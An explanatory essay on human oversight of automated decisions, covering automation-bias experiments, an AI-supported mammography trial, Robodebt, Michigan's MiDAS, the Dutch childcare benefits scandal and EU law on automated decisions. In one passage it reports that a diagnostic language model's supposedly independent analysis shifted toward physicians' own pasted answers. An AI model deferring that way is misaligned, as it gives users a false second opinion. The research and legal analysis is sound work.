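Experiments with planted errors also show what people do in a test, which may differ from what they do at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations, where some physicians received assessments from a language model. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish their clinical notes from those of physicians without the assessments, and the trial found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The researchers take this as strong evidence that physicians did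 not copy the model. But physicians might already have agreed with the model, and comparing notes cannot show how many of its errors they would have caught.

### When a human check adds little

Governments began to rely on human review before most of this evidence existed. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input, a phrase with its own legal difficulties. Green argued that all three approaches assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, which the evidence contradicts.

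Green gives examples of people trusting algorithms too much and of people overriding them badly. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which raised detention rates, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that oversight is good. Green adds that a reviewer who cannot catch errors does harm, because the reviewer's presence makes a bad algorithm look safe and gives the agency and the vendor someone to blame.

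Even then, the evidence was mixed. Green himself cites a study of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Some of the judges may also have weighed factors that a risk score leaves out, although that would hardly excuse the racial disparity.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two groups' average performance in standard deviations, so that results from different tasks could be combined. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). More than 95% of the systems were advisory, meaning that a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

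One experiment in their data shows why the average leaves out so much. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake and identified birds in photographs, in both cases with an AI that was right 73% of the time.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Participants' overrides of the AI led to about 40 more errors per 1,000 cases on hotel reviews than always accepting its answers would have, but 170 fewer on birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The wider data fit this idea. People and AI together did better than either alone when the person was stronger (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54).

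The hotel-review result also shows that automation bias is not the only problem. If people had simply followed the AI too much, they would have scored close to 73%, but they scored lower because they rejected good advice.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. The same three researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments and updates the analysis by itself. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), they report 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experimenters test the AI alone. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, but the same pattern has now appeared in two nearly separate sets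 of studies.

Both analyses undermine the belief that adding a competent person to a better machine will produce better results than the machine alone. They don't justify removing every reviewer, because they count only performance on the measured task. The loan officer in the bank's branch was useful because of a fact that the model did not have.

### A trial in which the combination worked

The best evidence that AI advice can work at scale comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to either that procedure or AI-supported screening.

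*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial in which software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and those with lower scores went to one. The AI's score therefore determined how many radiologists read each scan, under a rule that the trial's designers had set. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, 92% of those in the AI group had a score below 10.

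The system also advised radiologists, who could see its score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they read the images once without further help and then again with marks on suspicious areas. They alone decided whether to recall a woman for more tests.

There is unusually good evidence that the radiologists made the decisions themselves. Lång and colleagues told them to recall everyone in the top 1% of risk, apart from obvious false alarms. The software flagged 490 women in this group. The radiologists recalled 189 and overrode the default for the other 61%. Of the women they recalled, 136 had cancer.

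The final results favour the AI group:

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the group screened with AI and 93 in the group screened without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether AI was meaningfully worse, and it found that it was not. In the interim analysis, radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings.

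The marks and scores are advisory when a radiologist weighs them, but the routing is authoritative because it determines whether a woman gets a second reader, and nobody reviews that choice before it takes effect. Routing could have caused harm that no radiologist would notice, since a lone reader who knows that a scan scored 3 may look less carefully, and no colleague will look again. In the interim analysis, radiologists found only six cancers among 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7, which might mean that there were few to find or that the radiologists missed many. Missed cancers would tend to appear later as interval cancers, so the final result is reassuring about the routing as well as the advice.

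The trial tested the marks, scores and routing together, so its results cannot show how much each contributed. It took place at one reading centre, where 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and it did not measure deaths or how many harmless cancers were treated.

Lång and colleagues designed the procedure to make use of the AI's influence on radiologists, expecting low scores to make them less ready to raise false alarms and high scores to make them more alert. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish-developed approach, which hides the AI's results from radiologists entirely. Two of them read each scan, and a high AI score sends it to a joint meeting even if neither found it suspicious. This keeps their readings independent of the AI but does not reduce their workload.

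### Deciding first, explanations and written reasons

The most common remedy for automation bias is to make people commit to an answer before they see the advice. The supervisor would read the email and enter $120 before seeing the assistant's $60. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that this reduces over-reliance. Committing first makes the disagreement visible and gives the deployer a record of unaided judgement, which is needed to calculate what the advice changed.

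It is less clear that deciding first produces better decisions. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American physicians to see a language model's diagnosis either before or after forming their own. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's diagnosis first and 82% when they decided first, against 75% with conventional resources. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant, but on final diagnoses and next steps the physicians who saw the AI's diagnosis first did 8.9 points better. The AI alone scored at least 87%, so deferring to it was usually wise. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's answers, and deciding first ought to help most when the AI is wrong. Chanda and colleagues' physicians decided first but still abandoned 17 of 48 right answers when the assistant was wrong.

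Everett and colleagues also saw signs that physicians' answers influenced the model. In the group that decided first, physicians pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently first, but the transcripts suggested that its analysis shifted towards the physicians' answers. A second opinion is not independent if the system has already read the first one. The deployer can avoid this by running the analysis before the system receives the physician's view.

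Evidence is mixed on whether explaining an AI's recommendations helps people make better decisions. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference. Their 2026 update links explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but this is an exploratory comparison between different experiments. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

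*Trusting the Tool* offers a way to reconcile these findings. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is much easier than solving the problem from scratch, and can increase it otherwise. A mark on a mammogram shows a radiologist where to look, and one look may be enough to check it, but a paragraph of fluent reasoning about a rare disease takes nearly as much knowledge to check as to write. For the boots, a photograph of the zip beside the draft would probably help the supervisor more than a paragraph on why the assistant diagnosed wear.

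Training is another popular safeguard against wrong AI advice, but Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately after wrong advice from a language model. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

A deployer could also require written reasons. Sánchez supports the advice that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, giving a reason other than that the system made it. This advice is sensible but does not come from a trial. Many systems ask for a reason only when the reviewer disagrees, which makes agreeing quicker and may worsen the bias the requirement is meant to control. Asking for a reason either way removes that incentive, but it adds work, and staff soon start pasting the same sentence into every file.

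Green's remedy places requirements on the organisation rather than the reviewer. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to publish evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works and get public approval. The Swedish trial provides this kind of evidence, but it took years and involved 106,000 women. A retailer can run a smaller test by slipping 50 drafts with known errors into the supervisor's queue, holding back the payments, and counting how many of the drafts the supervisor stops.

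## How an automated output gains authority over people

The supervisor at the shoe retailer can at least stop a bad draft. Nobody does this for a customer who receives one of the retailer's refusal letters, because the clerk who sends it cannot open the order. The same letter from a stranger would have no effect. It costs the customer money only because of the arrangements the retailer has made around the software.

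Public libraries have used similar arrangements for decades. Suppose a library's computer charges 20 cents for each day a book is overdue, under rules that every borrower accepts on joining. It adds the fine to the borrower's account without a librarian looking at it, and stops lending to the borrower when the total reaches $10. If a borrower returns a book on time but nobody scans it, the borrower has to come in and persuade someone that the book was returned on time.

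Four things give the fine its authority: a legal or organisational power behind it, an effect that follows by default, enforcement, and a burden on the affected person to get it undone. Without the library's power to charge, the borrower could ignore the fine. If a librarian had to check the shelves and approve each fine, the computer's output would be advisory. If the library never blocked an account, borrowers would still owe the money but could put off paying forever. And if the library had to prove that a disputed book came back late, a borrower could get a mistaken fine cancelled with one phone call.

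The first two are enough to make an output authoritative. The other two, enforcement and the burden of undoing the output, determine how much harm a mistake does. None of the four requires advanced AI or planning, since the library's program only subtracts one date from another.

### Robodebt: division by 26

Australian welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight. Under the Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, the government checked these reports against tax records. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* describes how the Department of Human Services divided a person's yearly income by 26 to estimate their income for each fortnight. If the estimate did not match what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt.

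A student might work full time for half the year, earning $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then study and claim a benefit for the other half. The student correctly reports zero income for each fortnight on benefit. But the software spreads the $26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, finds $1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 on benefit, and bills the student for overpayments that never happened. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the later inquiry, explains that averaging assumes steady earnings throughout the year. Steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year does not coincide with the tax year.

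The debt could be created without an official's approval. To show that an average misstated their income, a recipient needed evidence of what they earned in each fortnight, perhaps from an employer that had since closed. Some people took out loans or used credit cards to pay.

Information Age reports that 526,000 people received robodebt notices. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the number of people whom the government unlawfully billed at over 400,000, for a total of $1.73 billion. The counts may differ because some people who received a notice did not end up with an unlawful debt.

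The scheme continued even though its error was not hard to find. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals rejected income averaging in numerous cases, and several oversight agencies held inquiries. A tribunal member could cancel one person's debt, but the formula kept producing debts for other people. A Royal Commission, Australia's most formal kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It found that the scheme produced wrong results and calculated income in a way that the Social Security Act did not allow, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary from the country's financial regulator.

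Robodebt lacked the legal power it appeared to have. The department treated averaged income as proof of a debt and sent out notices, and recipients had little reason to suspect that the government had misread its own law. An output that only appears to have legal power can therefore hold authority over people for years.

### MiDAS: collecting before the hearing

The Michigan Supreme Court confirmed in *Michigan Unemployment Ins. Agy. v. Lucente*, summarised by Justia, that the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency has legal power to make findings of fraud. The dispute over the agency's software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), concerned how the agency used that power. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), before the same court, former claimants alleged that the agency used MiDAS to find that they had received benefits improperly, then took money from their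 wages and tax refunds without proper notice or a chance to be heard.

Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits until March 2014. That December the agency told him that he had been ineligible, had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested on time through the agency's website. The agency forwarded his protest to the state's hearing system, which sent it back, and in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund. In September, after reviewing the information he had submitted, it accepted that he had been eligible all along and had hidden nothing. It then returned his money.

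Teddy Broe did not know he had anything to appeal, because the agency had sent its notices to an online account he had stopped using once he no longer received benefits. By the time he wrote to the agency in April 2015, penalties and interest had brought his bill to more than $8,000. The agency took his tax refunds in May and initially rejected his appeal as too late, but decided in his favour in November.

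Staff could therefore correct the output, and in both cases they did, but only after the agency had taken the money. It is harder to establish whether MiDAS used fixed rules or a learned model. The lawsuit did not depend on the answer, because it concerned what the agency did with a finding of fraud. The court ruled four to three that the claimants could seek money damages from the state if they proved their allegations. Two of the dissenting judges thought only the legislature could create such a right to sue. The third objected to the majority's new test and would have refused damages under an older one.

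The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that it reversed 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year. At that rate, about 13,300 of the 28,000 findings would have been wrong, although the rate may have been different for cases reviewed earlier. The figure also does not separate MiDAS's errors from those of staff.

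### The Dutch benefits scandal: a learned score and a fixed rule

The Dutch tax authorities pay childcare benefit in advance and calculate the final amount later, so even an honest parent may have to repay some of it. In 2013 they adopted a model to estimate which applications were likely to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model, relying largely on an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority.

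This was a learned model. Its developers compared past correct applications with incorrect ones, and the system could adjust itself as it processed more. It scored each new application on several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The more an application resembled earlier incorrect ones, the higher its total score.

The authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically. The highest-scoring ones went to a civil servant, and payments to those parents stopped immediately. The civil servant could label an application fraudulent but was not told why its score was high. A person therefore made the finding of fraud, but only after the family had stopped receiving payments.

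A much cruder rule applied later. If a parent whom officials had labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authorities assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent could no longer repay in instalments. This rule required no machine learning, yet it could make a large debt impossible to repay.

People disagree about how much to blame the software. NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) quotes a witness who insisted that these "were not automated decisions" and that someone had made them on purpose. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of its first inquiry, concentrated on ministers and senior officials and left risk profiles out of its remit. It criticised a law without a hardship clause and an "all or nothing" approach under which a family could lose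 its whole allowance over a small error. Amnesty itself calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. The model affected which families came under suspicion, but the consequences depended on laws and policies that people had written.

By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, though the model had not selected all of them. Dutch News' *Children of benefit scandal parents still pay the price* (2025) reports that between 2,000 and 3,000 children were removed from their homes after the authorities demanded repayment from their parents. A special committee concluded that the scandal had played a crucial role in the removals. It interviewed 35 children and 61 parents who had volunteered, so the interviews cannot show how often the debt was decisive.

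In 2017, the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, exposed the treatment of several hundred families. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Power behind the output** | Apparent only: averaging broke the law | Statutory power to find fraud | Statutory power to grant and reclaim benefits |
| **Effect by default** | A debt | A finding of fraud, with penalties | Approval for low scores, suspension for the highest |
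| **Enforcement** | Debt notices and outside collectors | Money taken from wages and tax refunds | Payments stopped and earlier benefits reclaimed |
| **Burden on the person** | Disprove an average | Notice the message and appeal in time | Supply evidence without knowing what was missing |

### What Citron and Lazar think people deserve

The legal scholar Danielle Citron anticipated much of this in *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008). American administrative law, she explains, requires an agency to let the public take part when it makes a general rule, and to give a person notice and a hearing when it applies a rule to them. Automated systems make and apply rules at once, without either protection. Programmers inevitably change a rule when they turn it into code, and neither voters nor courts can review the change. Robodebt fits her description closely. Dividing by 26 replaced the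 legal method of calculating income, but the change took effect as if it were only a way of processing claims.

Citron argues that hearings do not fix this, partly because people often receive no meaningful notice and partly because hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right. She also objects to the usual test for how much procedure a person should get, which comes from the Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge* and weighs the cost of extra procedure against its benefits. Suppose it costs $200,000 to find out why a program makes a particular mistake, and the mistake costs each claimant $500. The investigation is not worth the money for one claimant. If the program makes the same mistake 10,000 times, the investigation could save claimants $5 million, but a court that considers one claimant at a time does not count that total.

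Citron proposes replacing part of the contest between claimant and agency with "inquisitorial" quality control, in which officials look for errors themselves instead of waiting for a claimant to prove one. Robodebt suggests a limit to this remedy, since the scheme continued even though several oversight agencies looked into it. The Royal Commission recommended a body with power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. Unless such a body can also stop a system, departments could ignore its reports.

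In *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar considers power more generally. He uses the term for automated systems that some people use to exercise power over others, by largely determining what those others may know, what they may have and which options are open to them. His category is wider than authoritative AI because it includes search engines, which shape what people believe without ruling on their entitlements, and risk scores that a judge consults before deciding. As in the library example, the technology need not be sophisticated. Lazar says that many of the same ethical questions arise whether a system uses a neural network, simple regression or old-fashioned symbolic rules.

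Lazar thinks that all power over others needs justifying, because it is in tension with individual freedom, with people's standing as equals and with their collective control over their own society. He sets three standards. The power must serve a justified end ("what"), follow proper procedures ("how") and be held by someone with a right to it ("who"). *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) illustrates the last standard with the example of setting someone's bail conditions. Magistrate Smith may set them, but Joe may not, even if he would choose excellent ones, because nobody gave him the job.

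*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) spells out the procedures the powerful must follow. They must use no more power than they need, apply rules that people can know in advance, treat like cases alike, and let anyone who faces an adverse decision see the reasons and mount a defence. There must also be a way to challenge and ultimately replace them. Any reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether these requirements are being met. To show why, Lazar imagines a town that secretly deputises 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record. When one of them orders you to pick up litter, you can't tell whether they are a constable or a busybody. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the constables any authority.

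Most scholars hold that governments owe an explanation mainly to the person affected, but Lazar thinks they owe it mainly to the political community. The Dutch case gives reasons to want both kinds of explanation. A parent needed to know which document was missing, which a general account of the model would not have shown. But the citizenship factor affected thousands of applications, and a parent could hardly have discovered it from one file.

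Some philosophers reject Lazar's second and third standards and hold that whoever uses power well has a right to it. Lazar replies that a good enough result can sometimes outweigh the objections to how someone obtained power, but only if no less objectionable method would have achieved it. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) uses his concept but considers the shift to automated governance inevitable and "potentially desirable", which makes legitimacy a task for the people who build these systems. Lazar, by contrast, argues that AI should not have governing power at all if it resembles today's machine learning, even if its aims match ours. In his later *Lecture I* (2024), he doubts that the most powerful models could meet even a basic requirement of publicity, because nobody can fully understand them.

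That worry applies better to the Dutch model than to Robodebt, which lasted more than four years even though anyone could follow its division by 26. The simplicity of the calculation did help tribunal members see what was wrong with it, whereas Dutch civil servants had only a score.

Lazar's examples from current AI are chatbots. When a user asks ChatGPT for an image that its operator does not allow, the model refuses, which Lazar describes as applying ambiguous terms of service automatically and without recourse. This case has all four elements: the terms give the company its power, the refusal takes effect by default, the software enforces it by producing nothing, and the user has to find a way around it. Much less is at stake than in a benefits claim, but the same arrangement would apply if a company used a language model to close accounts.

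### The case for letting the output stand

A language model could also have improved Robodebt. Current models can read payslips, so one could have used each fortnight's real earnings instead of an average and avoided most of the false debts. The system would still have raised the remaining debts by default and left recipients to disprove them. The case against automated authority depends partly on how well officials would do the same job.

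Dutch officials sometimes used their discretion terribly. After an alert about possible fraud by 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, staff investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Staff selected these applicants by searching a database by nationality, without using a model. The racial disparity among the American judges in Green's review is another reason to limit officials' discretion. An auditor can check whether a program uses citizenship and order that variable removed, but can't do the same with a civil servant's prejudices. However, somebody has to order the audit, and the Dutch model used citizenship for years.

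Treating like cases alike is one of Lazar's requirements, and software does this well, but only for the facts its designers included. Robodebt consistently assigned the same average income to a student who earned $26,000 in six months and a shop assistant who earned it evenly over the year, even though the law treated them differently.

Speed is a stronger argument for automating approvals than for automating refusals. The Dutch authorities' automatic approvals spared families a wait, and few people would want an official to reconsider every one. A mistaken approval also usually costs the agency money, whereas a mistaken refusal harms someone who may be unable to pay the rent. That is a good reason to automate approvals first, though a weaker one for a benefit that the state may later reclaim.

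Software was also more accurate than people in some of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, but an agency's software may not be. Michigan's 47.5% reversal rate is alarming, but only an equally careful review of findings that staff made unaided could show that people did better.

An agency can more easily find everyone affected by an automated error than by a human one. If a careless official misjudges 300 claims in different ways, someone has to reread all 300, whereas a department that discovers a faulty formula can rerun it and list the people affected within hours. Robodebt's victims had to wait years because the government kept using the formula, not because of the technology.

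### Whether a right of appeal is enough

People could appeal in all three cases, which is the usual answer to these objections, but the process failed at a different point each time. Broe's notices went to an account he no longer opened. Dutch parents knew their payments had stopped, but when they asked what was wrong with their applications, the tax authorities often did not answer. Bauserman received his notice and appealed on time, but the agency still took his refund.

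An appeal also needs someone who will take it seriously. For years the highest Dutch administrative court upheld the strict repayment rules. According to Verfassungsblog (2021), it began to consider whether a repayment was proportionate in 2019. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), from a second inquiry, concluded that the administrative courts had known about the devastating effects of these policies and ignored them. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021), from a body of constitutional experts, describes the failings as serious and systemic but says that the rule of law did eventually work. That may be true of the country's institutions, but it did little for a family that had already lost its home.

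Many Robodebt recipients who appealed to a tribunal won, but their wins did not help people who never appealed, who may be the majority in any mass scheme. Suppose an agency sends out 10,000 debt notices, of which 1,000 are wrong, and one in ten of the people wrongly billed appeals and wins. The agency records 100 reversals, which suggests an error rate of 1% when the real rate is 10%. If appealing were harder, fewer people would do it, and the system would look even more accurate.

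A right of appeal therefore protects people only if they learn about the decision and the reasons for it, keep their money while they wait, and get a hearing from someone prepared to overrule the computer. Even then, an appeal corrects the system only if the agency has to look for the same error in other people's cases. The second Dutch inquiry recommended a right to personal contact with officials, easier access to legal aid and a larger budget for the data protection authority. These measures would help people appeal, but people would still have to start the process themselves.

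A more direct remedy is to leave a person's money alone until an official with access to the file has confirmed a finding of fraud. This adds delay and salary costs, and some real fraudsters will spend the money before anyone can recover it. The evidence on automation bias also shows that an official who rushes through the files would add little. But Bauserman would have kept his tax refund while the agency worked out that he owed nothing.

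## Legal tests for who made the decision

Several laws attach duties to automated decisions before any appeal, such as telling people about the software or giving them a person to talk to. These laws must distinguish decisions made by software from decisions a person made with its help, and lawmakers have drawn that line in very different places. In California, a CV-ranking tool can fall outside the rules if a recruiter reads every CV carefully, but this makes no difference to the tool's status under the European Union's AI Act.

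### When a credit score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards, including a human who can intervene and a chance to contest the result.

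The word "solely" appears to make Article 22 easy to avoid. If an employee glances at a score before refusing a loan, the lender can argue that Article 22 no longer applies because a person took part.

In *Case C-634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a version of this argument. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information to its business partners, who made the actual decisions. After the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, she went to court in Wiesbaden, and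 that court asked the Court of Justice whether the score could itself be a decision.

The Court of Justice held that an agency that calculates a credit score is already making an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. To assess the effect on the applicant, the court relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse consumers a loan in almost all cases when their score is too low.

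The court placed the decision at a stage before the bank's staff handled OQ's application, when no person was involved. An employee's signature on the bank's letter would therefore not have helped SCHUFA, and the court did not examine what the staff did with the application.

The court also worried that the opposite reading would leave a gap in people's protection when two companies share an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything about her. The bank might have to give her one but would be unable to, because a bank generally does not know how the agency calculates its scores.

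The judgment sets no percentage for "strongly". A score presumably falls outside Article 22 if lenders often grant loans to people with low scores, but it is unclear how often they would have to do so.

Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) welcomes the ruling but points out that a score's legal status now depends, awkwardly, on what its buyer does with it. The same number could be a decision at a bank that looks at nothing else and information at a bank that weighs it with other evidence. Yet a credit agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it cannot know how every future buyer, including employers and insurers, will use the score. The commentary suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. It notes that the US Fair Credit Reporting Act already requires agencies to disclose scores, and the main factors that lowered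 them, regardless of how the scores are used.

The court's approach accurately describes how scores are used, since a score determines more of the decision at some banks than at others, but it places the duty on the agency while the bank controls the use. If a bank replaces its loan officers with a fixed cut-off, SCHUFA acquires new legal duties even though it has changed nothing and may not know that the bank has. An agency could require its customers to report how they use its scores, but they would have little reason to admit relying on them heavily.

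In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The new text would set out when organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. A company could also rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The word "solely" would stay, so the question of what takes a decision outside the article would remain. The proposal is part of a data law package that the European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on before it takes effect. A separate law from the same round of reforms, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force in July 2026 and did not change Article 22.

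### Two recruiters with the same record

The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision. Suppose a supermarket chain receives 1,000 applications for trainee manager jobs. A tool from an outside company scores each CV, ranks them all and proposes interviews for the top 100. The recruiter can invite or reject anyone. She drops 10 of the top 100 and invites 10 people from further down, so she follows the tool in 980 cases out of 1,000. Of the 900 applicants the tool did not propose, she rejects 890, or about 99%.

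She could produce this record by reading all 1,000 CVs, forming her own view of each applicant and agreeing with the tool about 980 of them. At three minutes per CV, this would take her 50 hours. She could also produce it by opening 30 CVs, changing 20 of the tool's proposals and approving the rest with a single click. The tool is advisory if she reads every CV, but if she opens only 30, it is authoritative for the other 970 applicants.

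The quick recruiter clearly draws strongly on the ranking, so the tool's supplier is probably making automated decisions about the applicants under the SCHUFA judgment. The careful recruiter is a harder case. Her 99% looks just like the German banks' "almost all cases", although the ranking did not determine her answers. A court could not tell this from the outcomes, so it would have to find out how she worked.

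If the supermarket had built the tool itself, there would be no outside supplier to hold responsible, and the case would depend on whether the recruiter was involved enough that the decision was not "solely" automated. Europe's data protection authorities say in their guidelines that the involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

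### The AI Act looks at the tool's purpose

The EU's AI Act applies to the recruitment tool before any recruiter uses it. The Act classes some systems as high-risk. These are still allowed, but their providers (the companies that develop them or put their name on them) must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. A system can be classed as high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, credit and public benefits. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), the entry on recruitment covers assessing, filtering and ranking candidates.

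Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system on this list if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing" the outcome of decision-making. The system must meet at least one of four conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May 2026, illustrate each of them:

| Exempt task | Could qualify | Goes too far |
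|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking them |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed assessment | Offering a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
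| Preparing for an assessment | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a result in the particular case |

The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts. Consultation ran until 23 July 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemptions could be narrower than many providers expect.

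On the draft's reading, a provider that meets one of the four conditions does not have to show separately that its system is low-risk. The phrase "materially influencing" keeps those conditions narrow. A system materially influences a decision if it affects its substance, and thereby its outcome. The draft adds that a system that produces a specific recommendation plays "a decisive role". The experiments on reliance do not support a claim that strong, since many physicians kept their own right answers when an assistant contradicted them. But the Act's wording requires only influence, and a recommendation can influence a decision without being decisive.

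A system that profiles people cannot use any of the exemptions. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. A customs system that rates the risk of a shipment from its route and container number evaluates goods, so it is not profiling. A CV-ranking tool evaluates people, and would be high-risk even if the Commission had been more lenient about rankings. Software that only looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions might meet the third condition, but it loses the exemption if it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

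The two recruiters are in the same position here. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, so it cannot take a system off the Annex III list. A provider may cite human involvement only as evidence that the system's task is narrow, preparatory or an improvement to finished work, and adding a requirement for human approval is not enough. In its earlier guidelines on what counts as an AI system, the Commission distinguished a recruitment tool that recommends from one that decides. Both kinds of tool are high-risk, so that distinction does not help the supermarket.

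The AI Act makes human oversight a duty, whereas under the GDPR a human reviewer may be a way to avoid the duties that come with an automated decision.

#### Linked systems and shifting purposes

A provider might try to qualify for an exemption by dividing its tool into parts. One program could extract dates and job titles from each CV, a second could convert them into years of experience, and a third could rank applicants by experience. Taken alone, the first program performs a narrow procedural task. But if the programs' joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, the draft treats them as a single system and none of them is exempt. A part stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and its output doesn't feed into the assessment of the case.

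The draft applies the same principle to agentic systems, by which it means systems that coordinate through linked actions. It does not single out systems that act without approval. If the supermarket let the tool email rejections by itself, the tool would become agentic in the sense of committing resources, but its classification would not change because it was already high-risk.

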